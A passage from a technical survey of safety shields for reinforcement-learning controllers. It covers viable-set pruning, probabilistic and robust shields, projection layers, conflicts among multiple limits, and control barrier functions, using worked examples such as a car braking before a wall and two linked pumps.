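The grid has about 10,000 cells before pruning. The controller has 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack from 3 to 15 degrees with four throttle settings from 25 to 100 percent. For each cell, the program simulates one step of each action from one representative state. The program keeps the cell if at least one action meets all five hard limits and leads to a cell that is also kept. Each remaining cell has 1 to 20 allowed actions, with fewer near the limits. A learning controller trains and flies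 using only those actions.

In the flight that Rastgoftar plots, the vehicle starts with a flight-path angle outside its soft bounds of plus or minus 5 degrees. The learned controller brings the angle back, altitude and speed settle towards their cruise values, and the vehicle breaks no hard limit. This is evidence that the controller can recover from that start with the actions left after pruning. It is only weak evidence that pruning dead ends helped, because the paper includes no flight with a one-step shield for comparison, and such a flight might have gone equally well.

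The allowed actions enforce only the hard limits, and the reward draws the vehicle towards cruise. Yet the paper also treats the vehicle's staying inside the soft bounds as a demonstration of the shield's guarantee.

The more serious weakness is that the program checks only one point in each cell, so its proof covers jumps between these representative points and not the continuous flight. If the 10,000 cells divide the four variables evenly, each variable has ten intervals. Even if the grid covered only the range within the soft bounds, each cell would then span 1.6 kilometres of altitude and 160 m/s of speed. Near cruise, dynamic pressure would be about 45 percent higher in a cell's lowest, fastest corner than in its highest, slowest one, so a representative state could comfortably meet the pressure limit while other states in its cell broke it. The training procedure also includes a reset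 after a hard-limit violation, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee held for the continuous model.

It is also unclear exactly which set the program computed. The formal definition keeps cells from which the vehicle can go on meeting the hard limits, but in the description of the simulation, the program removes cells from which safe actions cannot reach a goal set. These sets can differ. For example, a car stopped safely at the wall is viable, but if it cannot reverse, it can never reach a goal at 5 metres. Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty and robustness to future work, so the computed set has no margin for gusts or errors in the aerodynamic model.

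### When outcomes are random

If every action carries some chance of failure, strict pruning deletes every state. A probabilistic shield instead allows a limited risk. The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′), summed over the possible next states s′,

where r(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* falls back on the least risky ones. With a threshold of zero and an unlimited horizon, the method reduces to the pruning above.

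The risk over a whole run can exceed 1 percent even if the threshold at each step is 1 percent. The formula assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible after the current step, but it may take another 1 percent risk at the next step. A controller that takes a 1 percent risk 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of failing.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold, under which the shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action available. With δ at 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk. This rule always leaves at least one action, but it sets no absolute ceiling, so if the safest action carries a 40 percent risk, the same shield also allows one with an 80 percent risk.

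They calculated risk over only the next ten steps, partly because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 if the system runs forever. A short horizon can miss the dead ends that a shield should avoid. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a crossroads, where an agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other offers a higher reward but is dangerous. The shield's threshold was 5 percent. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the final controller took the dangerous road and 40.1 percent of its runs were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no run was unsafe.

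In another task, visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, the change was gradual. The share of unsafe runs fell from 47.1 percent with a horizon of 6 steps to 4 percent with 100 and 1.5 percent with 200, while the reward fell from 24.6 to 8.3 and then 1.2. Much of the reward under a short horizon came from taking risks that the shield did not account for.

### When the probabilities are uncertain too

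These calculations need the transition probabilities, which engineers often have to estimate from data. If an action has been safe in all 100 trials, its estimated failure probability is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval extends up to 3.6 percent. A robust shield assumes the worst value in the interval. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action with an estimated risk between 10 and 30 percent in an application that tolerates 20 percent. A robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield, which assumes the lowest value, allows it.

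Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute risk for a set of possible models. For each state and action, the set contains every probability distribution consistent with the intervals, and an imagined opponent picks the worst one. The lowest risk that the controller can secure then satisfies

r(s) = min over actions a, max over distributions μ in the set for (s, a), of the expected r(s′),

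with r = 1 in states where a violation has already occurred. This is the safety game again, except that the environment chooses among probabilities instead of among outcomes.

The shield also limits the risk that builds up over a run. It starts with a violation budget, say 5 percent, and at each step assigns a new budget to every possible next state. No state may receive less than its own minimum risk, and the expected new budget must not exceed the current one, even under the worst distribution in the set. If an action has two equally likely results, for example, the shield could assign 10 percent to one and zero to the other, as long as the second state can be kept completely safe. Since the expected budget never grows, the probability of a violation over the whole run stays within the original 5 percent.

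The guarantee carries over to the real system if the true probabilities lie in all the intervals at once. To keep the total error probability of 1,000 intervals at 5 percent, each interval must be much wider. For an action with no failures in 100 trials, the upper end rises from 3.6 to about 10 percent. Data alone also cannot prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the designer has to know which transitions can occur or assume that any possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

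In experiments on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields built from single best estimates often missed it when there were small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields' safety came with lower rewards on small samples, and in one version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide to construct a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method than the measured safety rates.

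A robust shield that has to learn while operating does not necessarily produce the safest controller. Brorholt and colleagues found that in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent settled early on an imperfect route. The shield then kept it on that route because the data made it look safer than less explored ones.

### What the computation costs

The computation is difficult because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten cells per variable, a system with four variables has 10,000 cells. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and therefore a trillion cells. On a finer grid with 100 cells per variable, six variables are enough to reach a trillion. In practice this limits full grids to roughly four to six variables, and each delayed command or stored resource adds another variable.

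Leaving out details that do not affect safety can greatly reduce the number of states. Jansen and colleagues reduced a Pac-Man game from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by ignoring which dots the player had already eaten. They then analysed small parts of the game separately, considered only ghosts close enough to matter within ten steps, and computed the risk from each ghost on its own. The largest maze still took 269,426 separate calculations and about five and a half hours on one processor core.

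The shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 percent with one ghost, and from 4 to 40 percent with two. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the player won no games with or without it. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to avoid being encircled by three or four ghosts. Treating the ghosts separately saved time, but it probably adds to the problem because it omits the joint calculation that several limits require. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, it can escape either ghost by running towards the other. The risk calculated for each ghost is then low, and so is any combination of the two risks, even though capture may be certain.

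Splitting the calculation loses nothing for two independent tanks with separate valves, and it replaces one large table with two small ones. But if limits share an actuator or a stored resource such as fuel, the variables that connect them must stay in the same calculation.

Full computation is worthwhile for a small system whose limits and dynamics stay fixed, because the finished table is fast to use and easy to inspect. It works poorly when obstacles appear during operation, because each one normally requires a new computation. For such systems, and for systems with many variables, designers usually settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, or check at each step that at least one safe way out remains.

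## Correcting an action when several limits bind at once

Once a shield has a condition for each limit, it still has to choose one action that meets them all. A shield that corrects by projection solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to aᵢᵀu ≤ bᵢ for every limit i,

where u₀ is the proposed action. The inequalities may come from a viable set or only from a prediction of the next step, and this determines whether the corrected action is also safe for later.

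### Two pumps and two limits

Suppose pump 1 moves water from a reservoir into a middle tank, and pump 2 moves it from there to users. Let u₁ and u₂ be the litres each pump moves in the next second. The reservoir holds only 1 litre more than its minimum, so u₁ ≤ 1. The middle tank is already at its minimum, so pump 2 may take out no more than pump 1 puts in (u₂ ≤ u₁). The controller proposes 2 litres for each pump.

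On a graph with u₁ on the horizontal axis and u₂ on the vertical axis, each limit is a straight line with the allowed actions on one side. The actions that satisfy both limits form a wedge to the left of the line u₁ = 1 and below the line u₂ = u₁. The tip of the wedge is at (1, 1), and the proposed action, (2, 2), is outside the wedge.

The nearest action that satisfies the reservoir's limit is (1, 2), but it would take the middle tank 1 litre below its minimum. The nearest correction for the middle tank is then (1.5, 1.5), which overdraws the reservoir by half a litre. Alternating between the two corrections halves the error each round but never removes it. Correcting for both limits together gives (1, 1), where both limits bind, meaning neither has any margin left.

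The two corrections interfere because the wedge is narrower than a right angle. If the lines crossed at a right angle, correcting for one limit would leave the other's margin unchanged. In a wider wedge, it would increase that margin.

### The safety layer of 2018

The best-known early shield of this kind avoids the joint problem by assuming that at most one limit binds at a time. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, placed it on top of a learned controller as a final "safety layer". For each limited quantity c, such as a temperature, they predict the next value with a model that is linear in the action a:

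c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

A small neural network computes the sensitivities g(s) from the state s. It learns them beforehand from recorded single steps, so the method needs no hand-written model of the system.

Let μ be the proposed action and C the cap on c. If μ keeps the predicted value within the cap, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the nearest allowed action lies on the line where the prediction equals C, and the shortest way there is at right angles to the line, along g. The corrected action is therefore a* = μ − λg for some λ > 0. Substituting this into c(s) + g(s)ᵀa* = C gives

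λ = (gᵀμ + c(s) − C) / gᵀg.

With several limits, the layer computes λ for each one, replaces negative values with zero, and corrects only for the limit with the largest λ. The calculation takes three lines of code. In the pump example, λ is 1 for the reservoir and 0 for the middle tank, so the layer chooses (1, 2) and drains the middle tank below its minimum.

Dalal and colleagues defend the assumption that only one limit binds at a time for a robot among obstacles, because only one obstacle is nearest at any moment. For limits that do intersect, they suggest treating the smaller of two distances as a single quantity. They also mention trying every combination of limits that might bind, an approach that later shields use.

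Inertia is a separate problem because the linear model has no term for changes that happen without an action. If engineers fitted the model to the car's position using random accelerations that average zero, they would get g = 0.125, and the model would omit the distance the car covers by coasting. At 9 metres and 6 m/s, it would predict that accelerating at +2 m/s² takes the car to 9.25 metres, but the car would reach 12.25 metres. Adding the missing term corrects the prediction, but the formula then returns an acceleration of −16 m/s², eight times what the brakes can deliver, because the problem it solves does not include the actuator range.

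Dalal and colleagues cope with inertia by relying on a safety margin, which they call "reasonable slack." They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the controller sets the velocity of a ball that must stay between 0 and 1 along each axis, and the layer starts correcting outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other two, the controller uses thrust to steer a spaceship between walls, with a margin of 0.05 in a corridor 1 unit wide.

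For each task, they trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions and then trained the controller ten times from different random starts. With the layer, no episode in any task ended in a violation. When they instead penalised the controller for coming near a boundary, it committed many violations at all six margins they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the controller with the layer learned to reach the target.

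These results are good, but the experiments don't test the difficult cases much. Dalal and colleagues counted a violation only when the object crossed the real boundary, so the ball could leave its tighter range without affecting the score. The controller also sets the ball's velocity directly, which removes most of the danger of looking only one step ahead. The spaceship has inertia, but a fixed margin protects it only up to some speed. The walls of the ball's cube meet at right angles, so corrections for different walls do not interfere. A year earlier, *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) gave an example of a one-step check leading into a dead end.

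Designers still use the single-limit formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) applies a version that can relax the limit, and *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the formula to correct torques. The second paper describes the projection as always feasible. This is true for a single inequality if the torque affects the limited quantity and is itself unbounded, but real motors have torque limits.

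### Solving for all the limits together

The projection problem is a quadratic program, meaning it has a squared objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers can handle many limits at once. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) kept the 2018 linear model but replaced the formula with a solver. They studied three agents that must not collide. Each agent constrains the others, so the assumption that only one limit binds does not suit them.

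A shield can also find the exact solution without a general solver. It guesses which limits bind, treats them as equations, and solves for the action and one multiplier λ per binding limit. The guess is right if no multiplier is negative and the action also meets the remaining limits. In the pump example there are four guesses:

- If no limit binds, the action stays at (2, 2), which overdraws the reservoir.
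- If only the reservoir's limit binds, the action is (1, 2), which drains the middle tank too far.
- If only the middle tank's limit binds, the action is again (2, 2).
- If both bind, the action is (1, 1) with multipliers 2 and 1, which passes.

Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, prove that this gives the exact solution for any number of limits if a solution exists and the binding limits are independent. Aircraft makers have reason to avoid a solver, because they would have to certify it for every flight condition and it may not finish in time. In the paper's tests on random problems, trying every guess was faster than the solver OSQP when there were many inputs and few limits, and slower when there were few inputs and many limits.

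Mestres and colleagues' simulation of three drones among 16 obstacles has 72 constraints and nine inputs, which gives almost 100 billion combinations of up to nine binding limits to guess from. Their shield therefore starts with the combination that was right at the previous step and calls a solver only when that combination fails the check. The solver ran at 112 of 2,000 steps, and the shield was 6.74 times faster on average than one that called the solver at every step.

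Full enumeration is practical for small problems. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to correct the three torques that turn a drone. Four of the five constraints keep roll and pitch within 60 degrees in either direction. The fifth, a Lyapunov condition, requires a combined measure of tilt error and rotation speed to shrink at a set rate. At most three independent constraints can bind on three torques, so there are 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 candidates.

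They also tested a faster approximation. It multiplies the current violations by a damped pseudo-inverse, Aᵀ(AAᵀ + δI)⁻¹, where the rows of A are the constraint directions and δ > 0 keeps the calculation stable when constraints nearly coincide. With δ = 0.1, one correction takes the pumps from (2, 2) to about (1.16, 1.24). This leaves the reservoir 0.16 litres over its limit and the middle tank 0.08 litres short. Repeating the correction reduces both errors. The method can also correct too much, because it tends to preserve the margins of limits that have room to spare.

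The table compares controllers that Cesareo and colleagues trained with different layers. The cascade corrects the tilt, scales the torque down to meet the Lyapunov condition, and then checks the tilt again.

| Layer | Mean sideways error on the training path (m) | Largest roll after a large initial offset | Longest violation (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 116.9° | 6 |
| Tilt limits only | 0.081 | 68.7° | 3 |
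| Cascade | 0.108 | 175.4° | 14 |
| Joint, damped approximation | 0.062 | 71.5° | 3 |
| Joint, exact | 0.069 | 99.9° | 9 |

The cascade does worst after a large offset because its scaling step reduces the torque almost to zero just when the drone needs a strong correction. This is good evidence against correcting for one limit after another. It is less clear why the exact solution did worse than the approximation. Each controller learned with its own layer, so the difference may come from what the controllers learned. The paper's conclusion that violations last at most three steps applies to the approximation but not to the exact solution.

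The exact program also had a solution at every step of every test, including those in which the drone rolled to 99.9 degrees. Its constraints use a one-step prediction and leave out the torque range, so a solution may require more torque than the motors can produce. Finding a solution is therefore weak evidence that the drone can stay within its limits.

Other approximate corrections also leave errors. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports violations of under 2 percent and lists four causes. One is that when more limits bind than there are inputs, a pseudo-inverse gives only a compromise between them. *SAGE* (2026), a shield for robots that work beside people, uses an approximation only in training and still checks every executed action with an exact program.

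Faster solvers are weakening the case for approximating to save time. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves programs with 89 to 312 inequalities during training with the solver qpax. *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that handles up to 16,384 programs at once on a graphics processor. In one learning task, training ran 4.6 times faster with this solver than with qpax.

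### A power grid with many lines

Grid operators often choose from a list of actions, so the projection formula does not apply. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built a shield for a simulated grid in which the controller can disconnect one line or do nothing. Each line's loading, its current flow divided by its capacity, must not exceed 1. Disconnecting an overloaded line sends its power through the others, so the shield has to check the limits together. It simulates one step and computes the highest line loading.

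In the main text, when a proposed action fails, the shield searches a short list for the acceptable action that changes the fewest controls, but in the appendix it replaces every rejected action with doing nothing. Doing nothing is also the smallest change from disconnecting a line, so the two versions differ only when doing nothing would overload a line too, which is when a search is most useful.

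Malik tested the controllers on a small grid after a forced line outage, in runs of up to 200 steps. An unshielded controller lasted 50 steps on average. Adding the shield raised this to 158, but the average peak loading was still 1.14, above the limit the shield should enforce. A two-level controller with the shield lasted all 200 steps with a peak of 0.85. The shield intervened only once in every four runs of this controller, so most of the improvement came from the controller.

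On a larger grid, all four controllers, even the unshielded one, lasted 200 steps, so this test cannot show that the shield helps a grid survive.

The tests give little evidence about whether an approved action leaves a safe action for later. The shielded runs that ended early may have reached dead ends through approved actions. The outage may also have overloaded lines immediately, or doing nothing may have been the wrong replacement. The reported averages cannot separate these causes. Malik leaves prediction over several steps to future work and mentions overloads that spread with a delay as a reason to add it.

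### Finding out which limits conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that with several limits and bounded actuators, the program may have a solution in only part of the state space. Designers can try to prove in advance that the limits are compatible throughout a region, but a shield still needs a response for states outside it.

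A solver normally reports only that it found no solution. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compute a number that also shows where the conflict lies. Let mᵢ(u) be the margin of limit i under action u. Their feasibility reserve is

M = min over weights λ, max over available actions u, of Σ λᵢmᵢ(u),

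where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If some weighted sum of the margins stays negative under every available action, no action can make all the margins nonnegative. The converse also holds when the conditions are linear in the action and the actuator range is convex, so a solution exists exactly when M ≥ 0.

In the earlier conflict between the wall and the minimum speed, the car is at 9.75 metres and moving at 1 m/s. The wall requires a ≤ −2 and the minimum speed requires a ≥ 0, so the margins are −a − 2 and a. With a weight of 1/2 on each margin, a cancels out and the weighted sum is −1 at any acceleration. M is therefore negative, which means the two limits conflict and stronger brakes would not help. At 9 metres and 6 m/s, the wall alone requires −16 m/s², and strong enough brakes would solve the problem.

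The limits with nonzero weights are the ones in conflict, and the weights can always be chosen so that these limits outnumber the inputs by at most one. Sah and Keshavan examined 52 conflicts among 6 to 16 simulated vehicles that had to keep their distance from one another. Relaxing the limits with nonzero weights restored a solution in 94 percent of cases, while rules such as relaxing the limit for the closest pair did so in only 4 to 6 percent.

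Some conflicts come from how a group divides the work. If two vehicles each take half the responsibility for avoiding a collision, one may be unable to do its half while the other could do more. Sah and Keshavan choose the shares that make the worst-placed vehicle's margin as large as possible. In fleets of unequal vehicles, this reduced the percentage of steps at which some vehicle had no solution from 51 percent with equal shares to 6.2 percent. The number of runs with a violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. Violations remained partly because, as they point out, the calculation covers only the current instant, so a division that works now can still lead to a state where some vehicle has no solution.

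### Choosing which limit to break

Giving every limit except the actuator range a slack variable, as controllers do for soft limits, ensures that the program always has a solution. However, a quadratic penalty on the slack leaves a small violation even when the shield could avoid one. Suppose a limit requires u ≤ 1, the controller proposes u = 2, and squared slack is weighted κ times as heavily as squared correction. The shield then exceeds the limit by 1/(1 + κ). *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* therefore cautions that positive slack does not prove that no acceptable action existed.

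A penalty proportional to the slack itself avoids this if its weight exceeds the largest multiplier of the original problem. In the pump example, with half the squared distance as the objective, any weight above 2 gives (1, 1) exactly. The multipliers vary with the state, so the minimum weight does too. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues chose a weight of 1,000 by inspection.

With safe starts and no disturbances, the shield had no collisions with or without slack. With random disturbances, the strict program had no solution in 56.7 percent of episodes. In 8,000 training episodes, the strict version had about 112,000 collisions, compared with 3,900 for the version with slack. When agents started in unsafe positions, the strict version had about 27,000 collisions and the version with slack about 4,000, though the version with slack also earned less reward. The comparison strongly favours slack, partly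 because the strict shield could not correct the action when its program had no solution.

Adding slack removes the guarantee that the system stays within the original limits. *Power System CBFs* (2026) shows that a known bound on the slack can still guarantee that the system stays within a correspondingly larger set. The designer then has to check whether that larger set is acceptable.

Designers can also give limits different priorities. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives more important limits larger slack weights. Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, keep the most important limit strict and relax only the others. A cascaded version of their method aims for smaller violations of the lower-ranked limits. They tested it on a four-legged robot walking through areas with different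 levels of danger. The robot's behaviour was sensitive to the weights, so they chose the weights by sampling.

If no division of responsibility works, Sah and Keshavan's program returns the action that makes the largest violation as small as possible. The table compares these responses for the car at 9.75 metres and 1 m/s. It assumes that the controller proposes +2 m/s² and that the slack penalties are large enough that the distance to that proposal does not matter.

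| Response | Acceleration (m/s²) | Next position (m) | Next speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the proposed action | +2 | 10.5 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10.25 | 1 |
| Minimise the larger of the two violations | −1 | 10.125 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic slack, with the wall weighted nine times as heavily | −1.8 | 10.025 | 0.1 |
| Keep the wall strict and relax the minimum speed | −2 | 10 | 0 |

When CALOS finds no solution, it executes the proposed action, while the shield in the appendix to Malik's paper does nothing. These are the two worst choices for the car. Minimising the larger violation breaks both limits, which is rarely sensible when one of them is a wall, and the result depends on the units the designer uses for each violation. Strict ranking keeps the car off the wall but gives up the minimum speed entirely.

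Ranking the limits works only if the actuators can satisfy the top-ranked one. When the car is 9 metres from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, no ranking can prevent a collision. Full braking is then the least harmful action, and a shield that hands over to a backup controller would also apply it.

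## Feedback rules that act before a limit is reached

Barrier functions keep the car out of dead ends by limiting how fast it may approach the wall while it is still some distance away. They turn each limit into an inequality on the current action that the shield can add to its quadratic program. They don't need a grid of states, so they also suit systems with many variables.

### The barrier condition

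A barrier function h is nonnegative on the set of states that the shield has to keep and negative outside it. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and the gain α is a positive number. When h is large, it may fall quickly. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. If h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Any other motion that meets the condition keeps h on or above that curve, so a system that starts in the set stays there. Designers can also replace αh with another strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.

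Suppose the controller could set the car's speed directly. If h is the distance to the wall, 10 − p, then ḣ is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α(10 − p). With α = 1, the car may drive at up to 4 m/s when it is 4 metres from the wall and up to 1 m/s when it is 1 metre away. A larger α lets the car slow down later.

Many systems have dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition is then linear in the action u, so several such conditions can be constraints in one quadratic program.

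### When the action appears only in a later derivative

The car's controller sets the acceleration, not the speed. The distance to the wall still changes at the rate −v, so the condition v ≤ α(10 − p) does not contain the action, and the shield cannot change whether it holds at a given instant. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show the same difficulty for a car that follows another. The relative degree of a limit is the number of times one has to differentiate its barrier function before the action appears. For the car's position, it is 1 with a speed command and 2 with an acceleration command. Actuator lag raises it further.

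Xiao and Belta treat the first condition as a new limit with a barrier of its own. They define

ψ₀ = h, ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + k₁ψ₀, ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + k₂ψ₁,

and continue until the action appears. If the shield keeps ψ₂ ≥ 0, then ψ₁ meets a barrier condition and stays nonnegative, and therefore ψ₀ does too. For the car,

ψ₁ = k₁(10 − p) − v and ψ₂ = −a − k₁v + k₂ψ₁.

With both gains equal to 1, the rule is a ≤ (10 − p) − 2v. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that this kind of construction protects only the states where every function in the chain is nonnegative. A car at 8 metres and 2.5 m/s can stop in time, but its ψ₁ is −0.5, so the guarantee does not cover it.

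The derivation also leaves out the strength of the brakes. At 6 metres and 4 m/s, ψ₀ is 4 and ψ₁ is 0, so the guarantee should apply. But the rule requires an acceleration of at most 4 − 8 = −4 m/s², twice the braking the car can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking at −2 m/s² would still stop the car exactly at the wall. The opposite error occurs at 4 metres and 5 m/s, where ψ₁ is 1. This state belongs to the set, but even full braking would stop the car only at 10.25 metres, past the wall.

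Raising k₂ does not help at 6 metres, because ψ₁ = 0 there and the rule reduces to a ≤ −k₁v. Lowering k₁ does help. Xiao and Belta suggest weakening the functions in the chain in this way when those functions conflict with the actuator range. The brakes suffice everywhere in the set between 0 and 10 metres only if k₁ is at most 0.45. This limits the car to at most 1.8 m/s at 4 metres from the wall, although 4 m/s would be safe there.

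### Building the braking distance into the barrier

A better barrier includes the strength of the brakes from the start. Write d for the distance to the wall, 10 − p. The car can stop within d if v ≤ 2√d, so let h = 2√d − v. This barrier has relative degree 1, because speed responds directly to acceleration. Its rate of change is −v/√d − a, and with a gain of 1 the rule becomes

a ≤ 2√d − v − v/√d.

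At 6 metres and 4 m/s, the rule requires −2 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. The brakes can meet the rule everywhere in the set because v is at most 2√d there. This means that 2√d − v is at least 0 and v/√d is at most 2, so the right-hand side is never below −2.

The table gives the highest acceleration, in m/s², that each rule allows. The last column is the exact limit for a car that holds each action for half a second.

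| Position and speed | Distance to the wall, both gains 1 | Braking distance, gain 1 | Viable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 m, 3 m/s | 1.75 | 1.49 | 2 |
| 4 m, 4 m/s | −2 | −0.73 | 0 |
| 6 m, 4 m/s | −4 (impossible) | −2 | −2 |
| 8 m, 2 m/s | −2 | −0.59 | 0 |

The braking-distance rule starts slowing the car somewhat earlier than necessary. A higher gain would delay the slowing, but the proof assumes that the shield updates the action continuously. With a gain of 2, the rule allows an acceleration of 0.16 m/s² at 4 metres. If the car holds that acceleration for half a second, it can no longer stop before 10.19 metres. A shield with a fixed sampling step therefore needs a lower gain, a margin or a faster update.

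Breeden and Panagou (2021) derive barriers of this kind more generally in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*. If a limit has relative degree 2 and the actuators can always slow the approach at a rate of a_max, their barrier is the current margin minus v²/(2a_max), where v is the speed of approach. For the car this is 10 − p − v²/4, the same function the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation gives. It describes the same set as 2√d − v.

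### One action for all the limits

The actuators may be able to satisfy each limit's barrier condition separately but not all of them together. The shield needs compatible barriers, meaning that a single available action meets every condition.

When all the limits act on a single input, each condition sets a lower or an upper bound on that input, and the actuator range adds one of each. An acceptable action exists exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound.

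Suppose the car must again keep its speed at or above 1 m/s. The barrier v − 1 with a gain of 1 gives a ≥ 1 − v. The interval test detects the known conflict with the wall at 9.75 metres and 1 m/s. At the start of the road, at 2 m/s, the acceleration must be between −1 and 3.7, which leaves the shield many acceptable actions. But a car that has to keep moving will still hit the wall from there. The interval test covers only the present instant, so a designer has to show that every state in the set passes it.

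In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues show how to do this for linear systems with linear limits. They group conditions that act along the same input direction. If the directions are independent and the actuators can move freely along each one, the interval test applies to each direction separately.

The bounds are linear in the state, so the states that pass the test are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Fx ≤ g. Let Ex ≤ f describe the region to certify. Every state in the region passes exactly when there is a matrix Λ, with no negative entries, such that

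ΛE = F and Λf ≤ g.

Such a matrix is a proof, because for any state in the region, Fx = ΛEx ≤ Λf ≤ g. F and g depend on the final gains γ, the last gain in each chain (k₂ for the car), and each entry is a constant plus a linear term in γ. One linear program can therefore find the proof and the gains together:

minimise wᵀγ subject to ΛE = F(γ), Λf ≤ g(γ), Λ ≥ 0 and γ ≥ γ_min,

where the weights w express which gains the designer most wants to keep small. The program needs no grid and no list of the region's corners.

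It cannot choose the earlier gains, such as k₁, because they change the region itself. If those gains are unsuitable, no final gain will work, as with the car at 6 metres. Mousavi and colleagues show that for a bounded region in which all the conditions share one final gain, checking the corners is enough to tell whether any gain works and to find the smallest one that does.

The first example is an object on a line with position x, velocity v and an acceleration between −2 and 2. It has five limits: x ≥ −1, x ≤ 2.5, v ≤ 2.5, x + v ≥ −1 and x − 3v ≥ −6. With the original gains, the region contained the state x = 2, v = −2.8, where the limit on x + v requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, above the maximum of 2. Higher final gains could not have fixed this design, because the region also contained the state x = 2.5, v = −3.5. That state is exactly at the limit on x + v, which requires an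 acceleration of at least 3.5 there whatever the final gain.

Mousavi and colleagues therefore reduced the first gain of the two position limits from 1 to 0.5, which shrinks the region so that it excludes both states. The linear conditions then hold for any common final gain γ of at least 7/19 (about 0.37). The corner at x = 2.5, v = −1.75 sets this minimum. There the limit on x + v requires an acceleration of at least 1.75 − 1.75γ, and the limit on x − 3v allows at most (13.75γ − 1.75)/3. With γ = 0.3, the acceleration would have to be at least 1.2 and at most 0.8. With γ = 0.4, the value they chose, any acceleration from 1.05 to 1.25 satisfies both limits.

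The second example is a nonlinear simulation of an aircraft that steers with its ailerons and rudder. The shield must keep the roll rate within 2 degrees per second, sideslip (the angle between the nose and the direction of flight) within 0.25 degrees, and the sideways load within 0.008 g. These limits give six conditions but only two input directions, because those for sideslip and sideways load both act through the rudder. When the shield covered only roll rate and sideslip, the load reached 0.00975 g. When it covered all three limits, the peaks were 1.984 degrees per second, 0.248 degrees and 0.00771 g. The shield needed no solver, because a suitable objective reduces the quadratic program to clamping two numbers. The test shows the value of including the load limit, but it is modest evidence of safety on a real aircraft, because it was a single 30-second manoeuvre without wind and the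 proof applies to the linear design model.

Disturbances and model errors narrow the interval from both sides. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, studies a two-wheeled balancing robot whose single torque command has to control both position and tilt. An observer estimates the disturbance during operation, and the shield tightens every condition by the largest error the estimate could have. In simulations of 16 extreme combinations of model errors, an acceptable torque always existed, but the smallest gap between the bounds was 0.007 N·m, or 0.6 percent of the 1.18 N·m maximum torque. The proof does not account for measurement noise or the effects of sampling, and either could close so small a gap.

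### Compatible by construction, or merged into one

For some systems, designers can rule out conflicts between limits in advance. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) covers systems with as many limited outputs as inputs, where the inputs can influence each output independently. Each output has a lower and an upper limit, and both limits use the same gains. The two resulting bounds on the input then stay a positive distance apart, so they never cross.

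If the car has to stay between 0 and 10 metres, for example, and both gains are 1, the bounds are

−p − 2v ≤ a ≤ 10 − p − 2v,

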